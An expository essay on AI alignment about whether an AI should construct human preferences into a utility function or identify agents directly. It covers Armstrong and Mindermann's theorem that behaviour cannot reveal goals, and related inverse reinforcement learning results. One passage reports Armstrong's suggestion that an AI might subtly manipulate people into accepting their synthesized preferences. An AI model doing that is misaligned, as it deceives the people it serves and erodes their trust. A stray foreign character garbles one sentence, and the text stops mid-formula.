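# Constructing Human Preferences or Identifying Agents Directly: Two Routes to Telling an AI What People Want

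## The question and the 2019 exchange that posed it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. Most proposals soon raise the question of how a machine could know what a person wants. Some researchers answer that somebody must first define the person's preferences and combine them into a single scale of better and worse, which the AI can then pursue. Others think the hard task is to find the person in a computer model of the physical world, where a person is one region of matter among others, and to recognise that region as something that pursues goals. Once a program can do that, a separate account of "preferences" may be unnecessary.

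The two views were debated in 2019 in the comments on a short forum post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The exchange uses a handful of technical terms without defining them.

### Preferences, utility functions and agents

A preference is a ranking of one situation above another. For example, someone may prefer a quiet flat to a cheap one. They may hold this ranking knowingly, or an observer may attribute it to them. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

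A utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite list of outcomes only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If both conditions hold, we can define u(x) as the number of outcomes on the list that x is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y matches or beats, so u(x) is no smaller than u(y). If x is strictly better than y, u(x) is larger, because x is included in its own count but not in y's. A person who prefers the quiet flat to the central one, the central one to the cheap one and the cheap one to the quiet one violates transitivity, and no three numbers can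 be ordered that way.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a complete and transitive ranking of gambles orders them by expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability) exactly when it meets two further conditions. Continuity requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Independence requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the preference.

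Independence is the condition people most famously break. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of five million to a 50 per cent chance of one million. If the utility of winning nothing is set at zero, the first preference implies u(1 million) > 0.9 × u(5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u(1 million) > 0.45 × u(5 million), which contradicts the second preference.

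*AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how an inconsistency of this kind can lose a person money. Using the figures above, suppose a switch is set to A, the certain million, and can be moved to B, the 90 per cent chance of five million. A dealer will toss a coin, and the person plays the selected gamble only if it lands heads. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 per cent chance of one million and B to a 45 per cent chance of five million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, A is a certain million again, and the person pays a second penny to move the switch back. They have then lost two cents and hold what they started with. The talk concludes that an agent which avoids such self-defeating patterns will behave as if it had a utility function. The argument does not establish that the agent contains such a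 function, and it gives no reason to think that people avoid these patterns.

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it may meet. A system can have a policy without having preferences. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of a newly hatched turtle. It walks towards the light because the sea used to be lighter than the land, and artificial lighting leads it astray. Animals that plan also need a model of their surroundings, or their plans will fail, and preferences, or every plan would be as good as any other.

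The same holds for machines. An AI's world model is its internal representation of how the world works, including the people in it. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, argues that as a system becomes more capable, its world model changes, and a goal that its designers defined naively in terms of the old model can then go badly wrong. An agent is, roughly, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. It is not obvious whether the turtle qualifies, and the difficulty of drawing that line precisely recurs throughout the dispute.

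Inverse reinforcement learning is the most familiar technical attempt to find out what somebody wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns a policy that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A commuter who always takes the slow road may enjoy the view, or may not know about the fast one. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about how competently the commuter pursues their goals. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong cites a proof he wrote with a co-author that behaviour alone cannot determine both the goals and the competence.

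### Armstrong's argument from the solution backwards

Armstrong had by then published a long research agenda for building a utility function from one person's preferences. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, his condensed version, starts from the claim that an AI needs a human "theory of mind" to infer what people want from what they do. People have this ability by instinct and cannot easily spell it out. Armstrong therefore expects that designers will have to build it into a machine deliberately, and that this will be very hard.

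In the 2019 post he came at the agenda from the other end. Suppose that an AI aligned with human preferences already exists. How did its makers get there? He saw four natural paths:

1. They used a proxy, some stand-in for human preferences that turned out to be good enough, and never defined what a preference is.
2. They kept the AI safe by correcting or restraining it, without giving it a full account of human values.
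3. They found some new method that belongs under none of the other headings.
4. They worked out an actual, grounded definition of human preferences.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong's example of a proxy is putting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or a virtual version of him, in a room for 500 years and hoping that something aligned comes out at the end. By comparison, he says, defining everything directly is "doing everything the hard way".

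The post's argument concerns the hard way, in which a grounded definition produced the aligned AI. Its makers would have needed a fundamental account of what a human preference is, since behaviour cannot supply one. They would also have needed a method for combining preferences that contradict one another or leave cases open, and a method for taking account of meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Both methods would have had to reach an answer instead of looping forever. For instance, a person might believe on principle that they should trust their gut, but have a gut feeling that they should follow their principles. A procedure that kept using each to decide whether to trust the other would never finish.

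These requirements closely match the parts of Armstrong's agenda. He proposes collecting a person's partial preferences (comparisons made inside a mental model of some small part of the world) and sorting them by level. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarizes the next step as aggregating them from the top level down into a utility function over whole histories of the world. Armstrong thought the overall structure, defining preferences and then combining them to produce an output, was inevitable. He regarded the rest as largely implementation and did not insist on his particular methods.

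As stated, the inevitability holds only for makers who took the fourth path. Some readers of the post gave reasons to think that the other paths lead back to the fourth, which would strengthen the conclusion. A team that relies on a proxy cannot say how accurate it is without an account of what it stands in for. A team that tries to limit an AI's impact must know which kinds of impact people care about, or it will overlook some that matter. Armstrong agreed with both points, though he held that low impact requires only a subset of human values. Another participant doubted that it requires learning human values at all.

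The point about proxies is the better of the two, but it only concerns how the makers could know that they had succeeded. A proxy could be good enough even if no one could prove it. Armstrong similarly qualifies his own claim in the Future of Life Institute interview. He argues that much of his agenda must get done "directly or indirectly" before any sensible alignment is possible, and he concedes that the claim depends heavily on those words.

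### The reply: a program that finds agents

One commenter took up the exercise of imagining a finished solution, but imagined a different one. It starts with a giant finite element model of some part of the world, which may or may not contain agents. Engineers use such models to simulate a bridge or an engine by dividing it into many small pieces and calculating how each affects its neighbours. Nothing in this model is labelled "person". A program called solution.py takes the model as input and returns a list of the subsystems that behave approximately like agents, each with an approximate utility function and a range of validity, the conditions under which that function describes the subsystem well.

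Would such a program need a method for combining contradictory preferences? Only, the commenter replied, if it constructed preferences as a distinct step to begin with. It could instead treat "subsystem with utility function" as a functional equation, which is an equation whose unknown is a function and not a number, and search for subsystems that come close to satisfying it. The comment contains no formula, but one simple way to write the condition would be

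π(x) ≈ argmaxₐ E[u | x, a] for every situation x in R.

Here π is the subsystem's policy, u its utility function and R the range of validity. The condition requires that in each situation x within R, the subsystem takes roughly the action a that would give it the highest expected utility. The program has to find the subsystem, u and R together. It does not list the subsystem's preferences and then add them up.

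The comment compresses an argument that is easier to assess in premises:

The first premise is that, to serve a person, an AI must determine which part of the physical world is that person and what it means for that part to have preferences.

Premise 2: This is the hard part of the problem. Synthesising a utility function from preferences is not.

Premise 3: A search for subsystems that approximately satisfy the condition above finds an agent and its utility function at the same time.

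Premise 4: A utility function found in this way has already dealt, implicitly, with contradictory and underdefined preferences.

A solution need not include a separate step that defines and combines preferences, and "preferences" may not be a useful intermediate concept.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Armstrong himself calls identifying people's internal models the most important part of his project, ahead of combining the pieces. Premise 2 is about where to put effort and does little to support the conclusion, since an easy stage may still be necessary. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises, which the comment presents as a picture of what a solution might look like, without a program to support them.

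Premise 3 leaves out a step. The program returns a list that might well contain a company or a thermostat alongside the human beings, and somebody still has to say which entries the AI should serve. Premise 4 depends on the word "approximately". If a man buys cigarettes every morning and throws them away every evening, a utility function that ignores the time of day cannot fit both habits. The search will return the function with the smallest error, and how the designers measure error will determine whether his mornings or his evenings count for more. The combining still happens, but within the definition of a good fit, where it is harder to see. Whether that is a better place for it is an open question.

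### What the reply gives up, and what it keeps

The comment ends by suggesting that preferences may not remain a useful concept, which sounds more radical than the program it describes. Two claims are easy to confuse here.

The modest claim is that a program can go from a model of the world to an agent's utility function without first defining individual preferences and combining them. The output, like Armstrong's, is a utility function for an AI to act on, so any danger in having a powerful AI maximise an imperfect utility function remains. An AI that acts on the function may also push the world outside the range in which the function was valid.

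The radical claim is that an AI doesn't need the utility function either, and can treat people well without ever computing how they rank outcomes, for example by leaving them in control of their own affairs. The solution.py comment doesn't support this claim. If anything, it makes the claim harder to defend, because the imagined program recognises an agent by finding a utility function that fits. Without that function, an AI would need another way to tell agents from everything else.

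General doubts about preferences are no reason to favour one of the two claims over the other either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which includes the thesis that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising preference satisfaction. A program that searches for subsystems with approximate utility functions relies on something very like that thesis, even if its code never refers to preferences.

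Separating the claims gives four positions. Armstrong holds that people must define preferences and construct a utility function from them. The commenter would have a program find agents and their utility functions in a single step. Those who accept the radical claim want an AI to protect the agents it finds, or to expand what they can do, without attributing utility functions to them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Armstrong in the same thread, expected a generally capable AI to learn what people want without a prior definition, provided that its makers could direct it to help people.

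## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

All four positions need some way to get from what people do to what they want, or at least to what would help or harm them. The proof that Armstrong cited in the interview shows that behaviour alone is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any goals. They also argue that favouring simple explanations does not pick out the sensible ones.

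### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. Someone with a perfect planner follows the best policy for R, while a procrastinator may have the same R but start too late.

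To decompose a person's policy π is to find a planner and a reward function such that

p(R) = π.

Any such pair is compatible with π. In the proof, the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation. More observation would teach it nothing, so any remaining uncertainty about R is not due to a lack of data.

Take a chess player who can either castle, which keeps a won position, or capture a pawn, which allows a forced mate. He captures the pawn and loses. Perhaps he wanted to win and played badly. Perhaps he wanted to lose and played well. There are stranger readings too:

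| What he wants | Worth of capturing | Worth of castling | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | −1 | 1 | Looks two moves ahead, misses the mate and picks the move that seems best |
| To lose | 1 | −1 | Picks the best move |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | 1 | 0 | Picks the best move |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Captures the pawn whatever it is worth |
| To avoid the moves he makes | −1 | 0 | Picks the worst move |

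Every row yields the same move.

It is natural to object that one move is too little to go on. The player developed his pieces sensibly for thirty moves, and someone who was good at losing would have given away his queen by move ten. This does count against "wants to lose and plays well", but an observer can repair that reading. One repair makes the reward more specific: he wants to lose without anyone noticing that he meant to. Another keeps the reward and changes the planner. Write −p for the planner that does, for any reward, what p would do for the opposite reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If a fallible planner p and the wish to win, R, produce the player's moves, then

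−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The planner −p and the wish to lose therefore produce the same moves, in this game and in every other.

Asking him what he wanted does not settle the question either. He may groan when he sees the mate, book lessons and tell his friends that he wanted to win, but these are all things he does, so they are part of π and every compatible pair already accounts for them. His answer is evidence about his goals only if people usually tell the truth about what they want, which is a reasonable assumption but one that his behaviour cannot establish.

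### Pairs that fit any policy

The last three readings in the table have nothing to do with chess. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct a version of each for any policy π:

- A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function pays 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action. On this reading the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
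- An indifferent planner returns π whatever reward it receives, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the first one with its sign reversed. On this reading everything the person does is a mistake.

The indifferent planner is enough to prove the basic theorem. It ignores its input, so an observer can pair it with any reward function. Therefore, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this proof trivial.

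An AI that accepted the first of these pairs would help the chess player keep making the same blunders. If it accepted the third, it would try to stop him doing whatever he was inclined to do. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a result about corrupted rewards to quantify the danger. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn and what the AI's policy earns. Whatever policy the AI adopts, some reward function compatible with all its observations gives it at least half of the largest regret possible.

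### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. One might hope to choose among planners and rewards the same way, since "He wants to win and sees two moves ahead" sounds simpler than a list of what the player would do in every position.

The argument against this uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(X), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs X. Suppose that a program outputs some compatible pair (p, R). Adding one instruction, "apply p to R", turns it into a program that outputs π. So K(π) can exceed K(p, R) only slightly. Now start from a program that outputs π. A few more lines attach a zero reward and wrap π in a planner that always returns it. Putting the two steps together,

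K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the added code. This holds for every compatible pair, including the sensible one, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs obey the same kind of bound. The short description of the chess player does not escape it, because anyone who can write that description can also run it to generate his moves.

A similar argument applies to the reversed goals. The pair (−p, −R) differs from (p, R) only by two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity, and we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

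These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages of code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the added code is short. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to record which actions are errors and how large each error is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of the effect for each good, whereas the indifferent planner only reproduces the purchases. People also disagree about what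 counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people gambles that tend to lead people to violate the independence condition, participants differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture is plausible, but the claim in the paper's title does not depend on it. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. Even if it is false, the inequality means that the sensible pair can be at most a few lines shorter than the degenerate pairs, and the reversed pair is still about as short as the sensible one.

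Other measures of simplicity work little better. Penalising long running times does not rule out the indifferent planner, since running it takes about as long as running π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest, which splits the complexity between the planner and the reward as required.

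### The older ambiguity

Researchers knew long before this that behaviour underdetermines reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which in the terms used here fixes p as the perfect planner and leaves only R unknown. Many reward functions still fit the behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. The zero reward always fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by as much as possible.

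Part of this ambiguity has an exact form. Let h be any function that gives each situation a number, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a planner multiplies a reward for every step of delay. Define a new reward function

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. R′ pays a bonus for arriving in a good situation and takes it back on departure. Over a whole sequence of actions the bonuses cancel, apart from a constant fixed by the starting point, so the same policies remain best. A grandmaster would play the same moves for R as for R′. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem for a standard planner with some randomness in its choices: behaviour determines state-action rewards only up to such a function h, however rich the data.

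This is a milder problem than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. If a grandmaster always wins and the observer knows that she plays perfectly, R may be zero or may contain bonuses along the way, but it cannot be a reward for losing. The observer can also reduce the ambiguity by watching her in other environments, where different actions lead to different results. When the planner is unknown as well, new environments do not help, because the planner −p with the reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with R in all of them.

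### What added assumptions recover

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", which concern the reward, the planner or both, and which no observation of behaviour can establish. One example is that chess players usually want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

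In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) examined which assumptions are enough in practice to learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough, because someone who minimises the reversed reward in every task also plans consistently. So they added the assumption either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

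Shah and colleagues tested both on twelve simulated agents moving around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, some gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also chose their actions with random noise. A neural network modelled the unknown planner. To score an inferred reward function, they computed the optimal plan for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

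The method averaged 89.5 per cent with known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. It averaged 86.4 per cent with no known rewards but with a network that had first learned to imitate an optimal agent. Assuming every agent was optimal gave 67.0 per cent, and assuming a standard form of noise gave 79.7 per cent.

A system can become better at predicting what someone will do while learning almost nothing about what they want. When the researchers removed the assumption of near-optimality and trained the planner and the reward together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet when the walls of the grid moved, this version correctly predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that began by assuming near-optimality.

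Shah and colleagues were cautious about learning biases at all. An exact planner scored 98.1 per cent for the optimal agent, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the neural networks, and they concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner did best on all six agents without noise, but it fell to 8.7 per cent on the otherwise optimal agent with noise and averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve agents. None of the agents was human, and a real person may have different biases in different tasks, which would break the first assumption.

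A bias can even help an observer who understands it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

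### How wrong the assumed planner can be

Nobody will ever have an exact model of a human planner, so it matters what happens when the assumed model is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the usual planner models are robust to. The most robust is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well.

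A wrong value of β does little harm because it multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, which does not change the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a matching bound for a closely related planner, in which the loss grows with the square of the relative error. A 10 per cent error therefore causes a loss of at most one hundredth of a constant set by the problem.

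Other errors about the planner matter more. Skalse and Abate show that an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to recover the right optimal policies only if the person's most probable action in each situation is also the best one. Random slips satisfy this condition, but a systematic bias may violate it, as when the chess player reliably falls for the same trap.

Errors about the discount factor are even more damaging. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the observer's value for γ is even slightly wrong, they cannot guarantee that the error is below 0.5, and at 0.5 the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. The same is true if the observer is even slightly wrong about how actions lead to results. The formula for R′ shows how a small error in γ can have this effect. Suppose that an AI infers R′ instead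 of R and then plans with a slightly different discount factor γ′. The bonuses no longer cancel, which leaves (γ − γ′) times a discounted sum of the values of h along the way. Behaviour does not limit the size of h, so this remainder can outweigh the true reward even when γ′ is very close to γ.

This is hard to avoid because people do not seem to have a constant discount factor γ. They typically choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but sometimes choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow. All the standard planners assume a constant γ, so none of them correctly describes someone who makes both choices.

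These are worst cases, though, and a reward function with enormous hidden bonuses is an odd hypothesis about anyone. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the errors shrank as the model of behaviour improved. Their results show that an approximately correct planner does not guarantee an approximately correct reward, but they don't show how often the inference goes badly wrong for real people.

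In work from 2026, observers still need stronger assumptions to learn more about preferences from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well and whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. An observer can generally learn only which action this person prefers in each situation. Learning how they rank the other actions requires a stronger assumption about how they make mistakes. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), passive observation cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

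Economists face the same problem when they infer beliefs from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers can study a player's beliefs by assuming the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. It also reports that some predictions about what people would do in changed circumstances hold even when their rewards and beliefs are partly unknown. An AI may therefore predict some choices correctly without determining what the person wants.

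### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

The theorem shows that an observer cannot infer R from π alone, however capable the observer is and however much behaviour it sees. Together with the simplicity results, it also shows that a general preference for short descriptions does not make the inference possible. The observer in the proof already predicts the person perfectly, so the theorem does not limit prediction. It also does not apply to an observer that starts with normative assumptions or can examine the person's internal workings.

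Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how examining an agent's internal reasoning can help identify its preferences. Alice holds a full house and loses only if her opponent Bob has two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his betting that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone reading Alice's decision program could tell them apart, because one version calculates from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, while the other calculates from Bob's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose.

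This works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" represent what their labels suggest. A brain has no labels, so anyone examining one must decide what its states represent before inferring goals from them. Evidence about a person's inner workings therefore narrows the choice between planners only once someone has interpreted it.

The imagined solution.py has access to evidence beyond behaviour, because its input is a physical model of the whole system, but its search condition does not use that evidence. The condition requires only that a subsystem's actions roughly maximise some utility function. Any subsystem, even a stone, perfectly maximises a function that rewards exactly what it does. To reject that function, the program needs a further assumption, such as a prior favouring systems that pursue their goals intelligently. Armstrong's agenda instead relies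 on assumptions about how to interpret the comparisons people make in their mental models.

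## First position: construct a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong looks for preferences in what people think, because his own theorem shows that what they do cannot reveal them. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and judge that going with the friend would be better. Armstrong counts that judgement as a preference, whatever the person later says or does. In his 2019 research agenda, he sets out to combine a very large number of a person's judgements into one utility function for that person at that time. He gave this approach a little over a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and thought it 95 per cent likely that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

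### Finding the pieces

A partial preference compares two situations along one axis, such as being rich or poor, or taking the dark alley or the main road, and holds everything else fixed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong uses a cinema example to point out that the rest of the universe could be quite different without affecting the comparison. Each partial preference also has a weight that represents its strength. Armstrong trusts these inner comparisons more than what people say. People can lie about what they want, but they generally know when they are lying because their words differ from what they have pictured.

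This way of getting around the theorem still needs a normative assumption. We choose to count these comparisons as preferences, and no fact about the brain requires us to.

He needed several attempts to define a partial preference formally. His first definition split a possible world into the thing compared and its background, then fixed one better and one worse value for the thing compared. As *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* explains, this cannot express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". *Toy model piece #4* describes a deeper difficulty, that the split only works locally. We can imagine adding people to a village while everything else stays the same, but only up to perhaps a few thousand. A population of trillions would need a different background, such as a civilisation spread across the stars. A preference about population therefore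 covers only a small region of possible worlds, and a later stage has to extend it.

Before that, somebody has to work out what the parts of a mental model stand for. The sentence "I wish I was rich" is easy to read, but the同 wish is very hard to find in a mass of neurons. This is the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong treats it as an empirical question and says that an internal variable stands for something in the world if knowing the variable helps to predict that thing. He adds that the variables must be chosen with care to avoid overfitting, because anyone free to define complicated enough variables can find one that correlates with almost anything.

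He also relies on what he calls a web of connotations, meaning the other concepts that normally vary along with a given one. When these concepts stop varying together, it starts to matter which one a symbol refers to. For example, a preference for "natural" products has no clear meaning in a world full of new materials, but people who use the word often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply there.

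At any moment, a person has few partial preferences in mind. Armstrong fills the gaps with one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about an imagined situation. He allows a prompt like "Imagine that you and your family are in space" but not a long story, which may create the preference it was meant to reveal. An AI that both asks the questions and maximises the resulting utility function would have a reason to ask leading questions, so Armstrong also requires a learning process that the AI can't benefit from influencing.

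Even a short question can require too much reasoning for its answer to count as a basic preference. *Simple and composite partial preferences* uses the example of the fire at Notre-Dame, where ten firefighters could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them die. Few people have a ready judgement about whether the firefighters should go in. Most have to weigh the relic against an expected loss of one life, and they reach an answer by reasoning from several preferences. A synthesis that treated this answer as another basic preference would count those preferences twice.

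### Combining the pieces

In the interview, Armstrong says human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He considers only the last of these defects a really hard problem. Suppose voters elect someone who then begins to rule as an authoritarian. People have views about resisting tyranny and about accepting election results, and this case partly fits both. Armstrong thinks they have no preference here yet, because they have never considered such a situation.

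In the agenda's first step, a program groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group to all possible worlds, using only that group's narrow criterion. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere, but it would not cover anything else. The program then puts these extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. This sum allows compromises without special treatment, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

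Addition suits preferences about the world better than preferences about oneself. Wanting to understand black holes oneself, rather than wanting somebody to understand them, is an identity preference, and Armstrong thinks such preferences are more fragile. If two identity preferences are satisfied to degrees 10 and 0, their sum is higher than if both are at 4, even though the person has lost one completely. He suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, a function that stays close to the lowest value and so favors raising the least satisfied preference.

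Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences, so wanting to be more generous raises the weight of a person's generous preferences. A meta-preference does not win just because it is more abstract. A vague wish to live by some formal standard, for example, need not override a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong lets each meta-preference refer only to preferences below it, which prevents an endless loop between gut feelings and principles. People can also have views about the synthesis itself, for instance that simple preferences deserve extra weight. The program first combines those views by the standard method, then uses the result to adjust the method for all the preferences below them. How to handle preferences that refer to themselves remains an unsolved problem.

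The last stage checks the utility function for disastrous outcomes. The partial preferences already provide some protection because they include a strong preference against killing everyone, which steers the result away from that outcome. But some worries can't be expressed as partial preferences, and Armstrong would have the designers reserve a few of them to test the finished function.

No real AI could compute all this exactly, but Armstrong argues that a rough approximation would still prevent the worst failures. Suppose an AI considered ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can see at once that this conflicts with their other preferences, and a very intelligent AI would see it too. One reader objected that the synthesis is a separate algorithm, which cannot use the AI's intelligence. Armstrong replied that the intelligence helps the AI approximate an ideal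 that the designers have already defined. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument holds only if the definition is right.

### Why a utility function, and why construct it

Armstrong does not claim that people have utility functions. He wants to construct one mainly for stability. Agents with inconsistent preferences lose value pointlessly, as the person with the switch lost two cents, and he expects people to feel pressure to become consistent once they can alter their own minds. Inconsistent values will then drift until they settle somewhere, and he would rather start from an adequate stable point than leave the end point to chance. His other reason is that a utility function is easier to transfer between agents or situations than most descriptions of goals.

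The first reason depends on a forecast that human values will soon stop changing. It also has a drawback for people who regard moral growth as part of who they are. Armstrong can accommodate some growth, such as learning that a policy does not have the effects one hoped for, but he admits that going beyond that is harder. A schedule that slowly made people less selfish would feel like a cheat, because they would already know how their values would end up.

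He describes the function as constructed because no theory that assumes a person has a true utility function to discover provides a method for finding it. He is also wary of reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has revised their preferences until they agree with their meta-preferences. A person can reach it easily by having very simple preferences, or none. He argues that if many different minds would reach the same equilibrium, the process must discard most of what distinguished them. His own synthesis removes factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to bring happiness and respect, their utility function values happiness and respect, and an AI would steer them away from that person if the expectation were false. But the synthesis does not improve anyone's character, so an evil person would get an evil utility function.

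This worries readers who think there may be a moral truth. One of them wrote that if total hedonic utilitarianism (the theory that only the total of pleasure minus pain matters) were true, a synthesis that gave it a small share of the universe's resources would be a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory backed by compelling reasons, but that he thought such reasons were very unlikely to turn up.

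Another awkward case arises when someone is told what they really prefer and disagrees. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction so that they accept the result. More alarmingly, he also suggests that the AI might subtly manipulate them towards accepting it, if the designers were confident that doing so was safe. A reader pointed out that anyone who noticed the manipulation would trust the AI less.

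Armstrong's best argument for doing the theory first is that a definition of preferences is useful even to people who never carry out the synthesis. Designers often start from a rough method, such as believing what people say, and patch it each time it fails. An AI that is given only the patches cannot extend them to new failures. If it is instead given a definition of preferences as comparisons in mental models, it can recognise a lie as a gap between a person's statement and their mental model, and look for similar gaps elsewhere.

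### A robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

Armstrong worked through most of these stages in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). A robot stands in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt that carries bleggs (blue eggs) and rubes (red cubes). The belt moves one square to the right at every step and takes out of the room anything the robot does not pick up. Sloppy training has left the robot with slightly contradictory preferences. For rubes they are:

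- in the rube bin rather than the blegg bin, weight 20
- in the rube bin rather than on the floor, weight 12
- on the floor rather than in the blegg bin, weight 12
- on the floor rather than on the belt, weight 2

For bleggs, the two bins swap and every weight is 3 lower, with a minimum of 0, so the last preference has no weight. For both kinds of object, each step to the right along the belt is bad, with weight 1.

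The first three lines are inconsistent. If the rube bin is better than the floor by 12 and the floor is better than the blegg bin by 12, the rube bin should be better than the blegg bin by 24, but the robot gives that preference a weight of 20.

The plain weighted sum handles such cases badly. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* (2019), Armstrong considers someone who prefers A to both B and C, and B to each of C, D and E, all with weight 1. If each comparison gives the winner half a point and takes half a point from the loser, A scores 1 from two wins. B also scores 1, from three wins and one loss, even though the person prefers A to B. Because B appears in more comparisons, it has more chances to gain points, and one more win, over some outcome F, would put it ahead of A.

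His replacement treats a preference of weight w as a spring that tries to hold its two outcomes w apart. The synthesis looks for the utilities that minimise the total of

w × (w − gap)²,

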